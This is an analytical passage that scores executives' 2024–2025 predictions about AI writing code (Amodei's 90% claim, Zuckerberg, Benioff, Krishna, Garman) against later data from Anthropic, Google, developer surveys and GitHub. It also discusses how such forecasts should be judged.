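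Product manager openings are a weak indication of whether teams are shrinking, because a company that sets up more and smaller teams usually needs more product managers. Rachitsky reports that these openings have grown by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. The ratio of product manager openings to engineering openings has therefore risen by about 9% (1.56 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 1.09), as it would if teams were getting smaller. But companies might also want more product managers because AI now lets product managers build prototypes themselves. To find out whether teams are shrinking, researchers would need records of who is on each team, and no national source collects them.

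## How the predictions that have come due turned out

Five of the dated predictions have passed their deadlines, and two probably came true. Nobody wrote down a criterion for judging any of the five before the results arrived, so the table gives a reasonable one for each. The last three rows cover predictions that are still open or never had a firm deadline.

| Prediction | Criterion | Verdict | Confidence |
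|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | 90% of merged lines at Anthropic | False, but true about a year later | High |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code by March 2026 | 95% of merged lines at Anthropic | Did not happen, though "may" allowed for that | Fairly high |
| Zuckerberg: AI works like a mid-level engineer in 2025 | An AI system finishes ordinary projects, including vague ones, without close supervision | Probably false | Moderate |
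| Zuckerberg: AI writes most of Meta's code by October 2026 | More than half of new code | Probably true | Moderate |
| Benioff: Salesforce adds no engineers in 2025 | No more engineers at the end of the year than at the start | Probably true | Moderate |
| Krishna: AI could write 20–30% of code | AI's share of professional code stays at or below 30% | Too low | Fairly high |
| Garman: most developers possibly not coding in about 24 months | Most developers write no code by hand by mid-2026 | Probably did not happen, though his date was loose | Moderate |
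| Amodei: AI might do most or all of an engineer's work by January 2027 | AI handles most projects from finding out what users need to fixing outages | Open, looks unlikely | Moderate |

### Amodei's 90% at Anthropic

When Amodei made his prediction in March 2025, he did not say whose code he meant. Anthropic is the choice most favourable to him, because its engineers get its newest models first and have strong reasons to use them. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, chose Anthropic for its analysis, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. It counted lines merged into a shared codebase for the sort of work that employees do. It excluded AI-generated training data and probably also scripts that are run once and never merged. But it included code that nobody would have written without AI, which favours Amodei's prediction.

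By this count, AI wrote about half of Anthropic's code in October 2025, a month after the later of Amodei's two deadlines. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If the count included all code that was at all useful, including one-off scripts, AI's share was probably closer to 90% than 50%.

Redwood Research based its estimate partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders could not check it, but Anthropic's later figures fit it well. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. A straight line from 3% to 80% over those 15 months passes through 44% in October 2025. The share probably rose less steadily than that, but 90% in September 2025 would be hard to reconcile with either of Anthropic's figures.

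Amodei's forecast was barely more accurate than assuming no change. If the share rose from 3% to 50%, he was off by 40 percentage points and the no-change forecast by 47, which gives him a skill score of 0.15. If the true share at the deadline was 45%, his forecast was slightly less accurate than assuming no change. Redwood Research also suggests that "three to six months" implied roughly a 65% chance by the sixth month. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have received for giving it a 50% chance.

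### Amodei's defence

In September 2025, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He added that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In a conversation with Benioff that autumn, he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

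The point about engineers is fair, because he had never predicted that Anthropic would dismiss them. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026), he has since argued that a company usually needs "just as many software engineers" when Claude writes 90% of the code. They would edit the code, write the hardest tenth or supervise AI models. But this doesn't affect how much code Claude had written by the deadline.

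Amodei's answer about teams is much weaker than his original claim. For example, if AI wrote 90% of the code on teams that produced a quarter of Anthropic's code, and 37% on the other teams, the company-wide average would be only about 50%. Redwood Research criticised Amodei for never clearly correcting his original statement, and did not blame the journalists who reported it.

A wider definition of "code" probably explains part of the dispute. Anthropic says its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while its own figure of over 80% covers only lines merged for production. Counting scripts and experimental code is legitimate, but Amodei did not mention them when he made the forecast, and most people who heard "90% of the code" would not have thought of throwaway scripts.

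### When Anthropic reached 90%

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). This latest figure comes from the preliminary prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which the company updated on 2 November 2026. A statement in a prospectus deserves more trust than a remark on stage, since a company can face legal action for misleading investors.

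If "contributions" means merged lines, Claude's share at Anthropic passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the forecast, which had predicted three to six months. It may have passed 90% a little earlier if we exclude lines that ordinary programs generated automatically, since some of these were among the lines Anthropic did not attribute to Claude in May. For example, if Claude wrote 82% of all lines, people 8% and other programs 10% (invented figures), Claude wrote 91% of the lines written by Claude or people.

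The second half of Amodei's forecast, that AI might write essentially all the code by March 2026, did not come true for the company on the narrower count, though AI was already writing all the code for some individuals. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Cherny as saying he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, also said he no longer wrote any code.

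### The more favourable reassessment

On 13 March 2026, a year after the forecast made headlines, the technology blog Daring Fireball revisited it in *Claim Chowder* (2026). The blogger had marked the date in his calendar because he expected the forecast to look ridiculous. Instead, he thought AI might well be generating 90% or more of all new lines of code, and not only at Anthropic.

His explanation was that AI had mostly added code to what people were already writing, which can push AI's share past 90% without anyone typing less. He gave no measurements, but Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. The company says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had typed the same amount as in 2024, when AI wrote very little, Claude's share would have been 88% (1 − 1/8).

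Europa Press reports that the prospectus gives an increase of more than 45 times over 2024 for the three months to September. By the same reasoning, Claude's share would be about 98%, consistent with "more than 90%". A jump from eight to 45 in one quarter is so large that part of it may come from a change in method or from a few engineers running huge numbers of agents.

Each engineer is not necessarily getting 45 times as much done, since Anthropic calls even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports that merged pull requests per engineer had risen by 67% in early 2026, when engineers using Claude Code produced 70–90% of the company's code. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. A company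 where AI writes nine-tenths of the code could therefore still need most of its engineers to produce as much as before.

### Other companies and code in general

TechSpot reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Engineers approve the code before Google counts it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google had therefore reached a little over half of Amodei's 90% when his deadline passed, and was still short of it seven months later.

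Nobody has measured AI's share of code across the whole industry, so the best available figures come from surveys. In a survey about 2025 by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code, EconoTimes reports. The figure was 47% in JetBrains' 2026 survey, although 90% of developers used coding agents every week, according to *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026).

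These surveys can't settle whether Daring Fireball was right, because they average the shares that individual developers report rather than measuring AI's share of all code. Suppose nine developers each produce 1,000 lines, 40% of them with AI, while a tenth developer runs agents all day and produces 20,000 lines, 98% of them with AI. The reported shares would average 46%, but AI would have written 80% of the lines.

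Counting commits doesn't help much. Amplifying (2026), which tracks the use of coding tools, lists an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code wrote 4% of public commits on GitHub. The estimate leaves out every other AI tool and all private code, and one commit can contain ten lines or ten thousand. It may also be badly out of date. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. If people still made a billion a year and AI made all the rest, AI's share would be 93%. Some of the growth must have come from new users and older kinds of automation, so AI's share is probably between 4% and 93%, which is too wide a range to score forecasts against.

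| Code counted | Date | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged lines | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Anthropic, all useful code | October 2025 | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Anthropic, written with Claude Code's help | About January 2026 | 70–90% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, merged lines | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, code contributions | September 2026 | Over 90% | Europa Press |
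| Google, new code | Late 2025 | 50% | EconoTimes |
| Google, new code | April 2026 | 75% | EconoTimes |
| Sonar survey, generated or significantly assisted | 2025 | 42% | EconoTimes |
| JetBrains survey, AI-generated | 2026 | 47% | Cross |
| Public GitHub commits, Claude Code only | By August 2026 | 4% | Amplifying |

In September 2025, Amodei's forecast was clearly false for code in general. Whether it is true now depends on how much code the heaviest users of agents produce, which no survey has established.

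### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg predicted that Meta and its rivals would "probably" have an AI in 2025 that could be a sort of mid-level engineer. Mid-level engineers have to handle vague assignments, and AI was still poor at those at the end of the year. Anthropic used Claude to judge how often Claude Code sessions succeeded without the user having to correct them. It reports that the rate on the most open-ended problems was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That means the rate was about 26% in November 2025, even though Anthropic's staff know the tool better than almost anyone.

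Zuckerberg's forecast was probably false, because employers expect a mid-level engineer to do more than write code under an expert's direction. If the term refers only to that, the forecast arguably came true just in time, since Claude wrote every line of code that Cherny shipped in December 2025.

The dramatic change he told investors to expect in 2026 also seems to be late, at least at Meta. In July 2026 he told staff that agents had not accelerated as he had expected, which is good evidence because the admission went against his own interest.

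His April 2025 forecast, that AI would write most of Meta's code within 12 to 18 months, has done better. Meta has not published the share, but code changes to its internal platforms rose by 220% in a year. If people made as many changes as before and AI made all the extra ones, AI's share was at least 69% (2.2 ÷ 3.2). Meta's reported coding target is weaker evidence. Even if 65% of engineers wrote three-quarters of their code with AI, and all engineers wrote the same amount, this would guarantee only that 49% of the total was written with AI.

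### Benioff's hiring freeze

Benioff said in December 2024 that Salesforce would add no software engineers in 2025. The only published evidence about the outcome is his own statement in January 2026 that engineering headcount had stayed "mostly flat", at about 15,000. That could include a small rise, and even 2% would be 300 people, so staff records could still show that his prediction was wrong.

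The stronger prediction, that Salesforce would hire no new engineers at all, was almost certainly false, because keeping the total flat meant replacing engineers who left.

Salesforce's engineering staff had doubled in five years, growing by about 15% a year. At that pace, 15,000 engineers would have become 17,200 in a year, so Benioff's forecast of a flat headcount was much better than one that extended the trend. But he was predicting his own decision, so he deserves little credit for foresight.

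### Krishna, Garman and other forecasts without a firm deadline

Krishna rejected Amodei's forecast of 90% and predicted 20–30%. At Amodei's deadline, the actual figure at both Anthropic and Google was 50%, which is 25 percentage points from the midpoint of Krishna's range and 40 from Amodei's forecast. By September 2026, the figure at Anthropic was at least 90%, so Amodei's forecast was about right there and Krishna's was at least 65 points too low. For developers in general, JetBrains' figure of 47% is still closer to Krishna's forecast.

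Krishna's figure is less impressive given that AI was already producing more than a quarter of new code at Google when he spoke, as Fore mentioned in the article reporting his estimate. For the leading companies, he was in effect predicting no change. He also expected AI to make programmers more productive without making them unnecessary. The evidence supports this prediction better, since the number of American developers has probably grown, but he set no date for testing it.

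Garman made his remark in June 2024, so his 24 months ended in mid-2026, though he had added "or some amount of time". In JetBrains' 2026 survey, 47% of code came from AI, so most developers probably still wrote some themselves. But if "not coding" only means spending most of the week on other things, his forecast was already true when he made it, because the Microsoft developers surveyed in mid-2024 spent about 11% of their time coding.

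At Davos, Hassabis was more cautious than Amodei and expected AI to begin affecting internships and junior jobs in 2026. The shortfall in young people's employment in exposed occupations grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. But this was an easy forecast to get right, because the shortfall had appeared before he spoke and AI may be only part of the cause.

Cherny's forecasts come due on 31 December 2026. He expected Claude to be writing all the code at "many" other companies, which is vague enough that a few hundred start-ups might be enough to meet it.

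### Amodei's forecast for January 2027

At Davos, Amodei forecast that AI might soon do most or all of an engineer's work. The forecast runs to January 2027, so it has not yet failed.

So far, AI has taken over more of the work of writing code than of making decisions about it. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. In September 2026, Campbell reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work (*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is well short of "most", though the figure is an imperfect test because it covers more than software engineering.

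People also remain responsible for checking the result. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code, but the company calculated that such reviews would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck, which would be unlikely if AI were already doing the work end to end.

Progress since January has still been very fast. Europa Press reports that the company warns in its prospectus that, based on its own estimates and its expectations for future models, AI could soon speed up its own development dramatically. Next January, Anthropic might reasonably argue that Claude does most of its engineers' former tasks. But Amodei's forecast as he worded it will probably fail, because people still do most of the work of finding out what to build and answering for the result.

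### Where the forecasts went wrong

| Type of claim | Direction | Size | Timing | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Right for Amodei and Zuckerberg | Krishna too low | Amodei up to a year early, Zuckerberg probably on time | Amodei's figure fits Anthropic much better than the industry |
| Ability | Right | Zuckerberg overrated AI on vague tasks | Zuckerberg early, perhaps by less than a year | Narrower skills than "engineer" implies |
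| Hiring | Right at Salesforce | About right | On time | One company, whose chief executive controlled the result |
| Total headcount | No forecast due | No forecast due | No forecast due | No forecast due |

The bold forecasters were right about the direction of change in code and ability, and wrong mainly about the date. Anyone who dismissed them in 2025 because progress looked slow would have been badly surprised in 2026. The last row, which matters most to engineers, is empty because no dated forecast of a fall in the total number of engineers has yet come due. Amodei's forecast about code came true late, but that doesn't show that forecasts about jobs will come true.

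Amodei's defenders can reasonably say that a forecast that comes true a year late is still informative. Someone deciding in March 2025 what to teach students graduating in 2027 would have done better to listen to him than to Krishna, but a manager planning for that autumn would not have. If a company had cut 20 of its 100 engineers in September 2025, expecting the tools to be ready, and the tools arrived a year later, it would have gone without 20 engineer-years of work.

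AI's share of code was already rising and was likely to reach almost any figure below 100% eventually, so Amodei's forecast was informative mainly because it gave a date. Excusing any amount of lateness would ignore that date. One way to allow for lateness while still letting forecasts fail is to set the extra time in advance. If forecasters got twice the time they stated, Amodei would have had until March 2026 and would still have missed, because he needed between two and three times as long.

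One late forecast can't show whether Amodei tends to be early by a fixed amount of time or in proportion to how far ahead he is forecasting. The difference matters for his outer limit of mid-2030 for the loss of half of entry-level office jobs. If he tends to be a year early, that becomes mid-2031, but if things take three times as long as he expects, it becomes 2040.

### How much a handful of famous forecasts can prove

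Two correct forecasts out of five are compatible with almost any level of skill. If the five were independent and typical of executives' forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such forecasts that come true would run from 5% to 85%. They aren't independent, because three men made all five and four depend on how quickly the same few coding tools improved.

These forecasts aren't typical either. People remember Amodei's because it was startling, and the blogger at Daring Fireball saved it because he expected it to fail. Startling forecasts fail more often than dull ones, so a list of famous forecasts probably makes executives look worse at forecasting than they are. On the other hand, executives repeat their successful forecasts in interviews and stop mentioning the vaguer failures.

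Harsh scoring could make the sample of predictions less representative by discouraging chief executives from making specific ones. Redwood Research worried that its own criticism might do this, and praised Amodei for making a specific prediction. A fairer sample would include every dated statement about AI and coding that the heads of the fifty largest software companies made on earnings calls in 2025, and someone outside those companies would judge the results.
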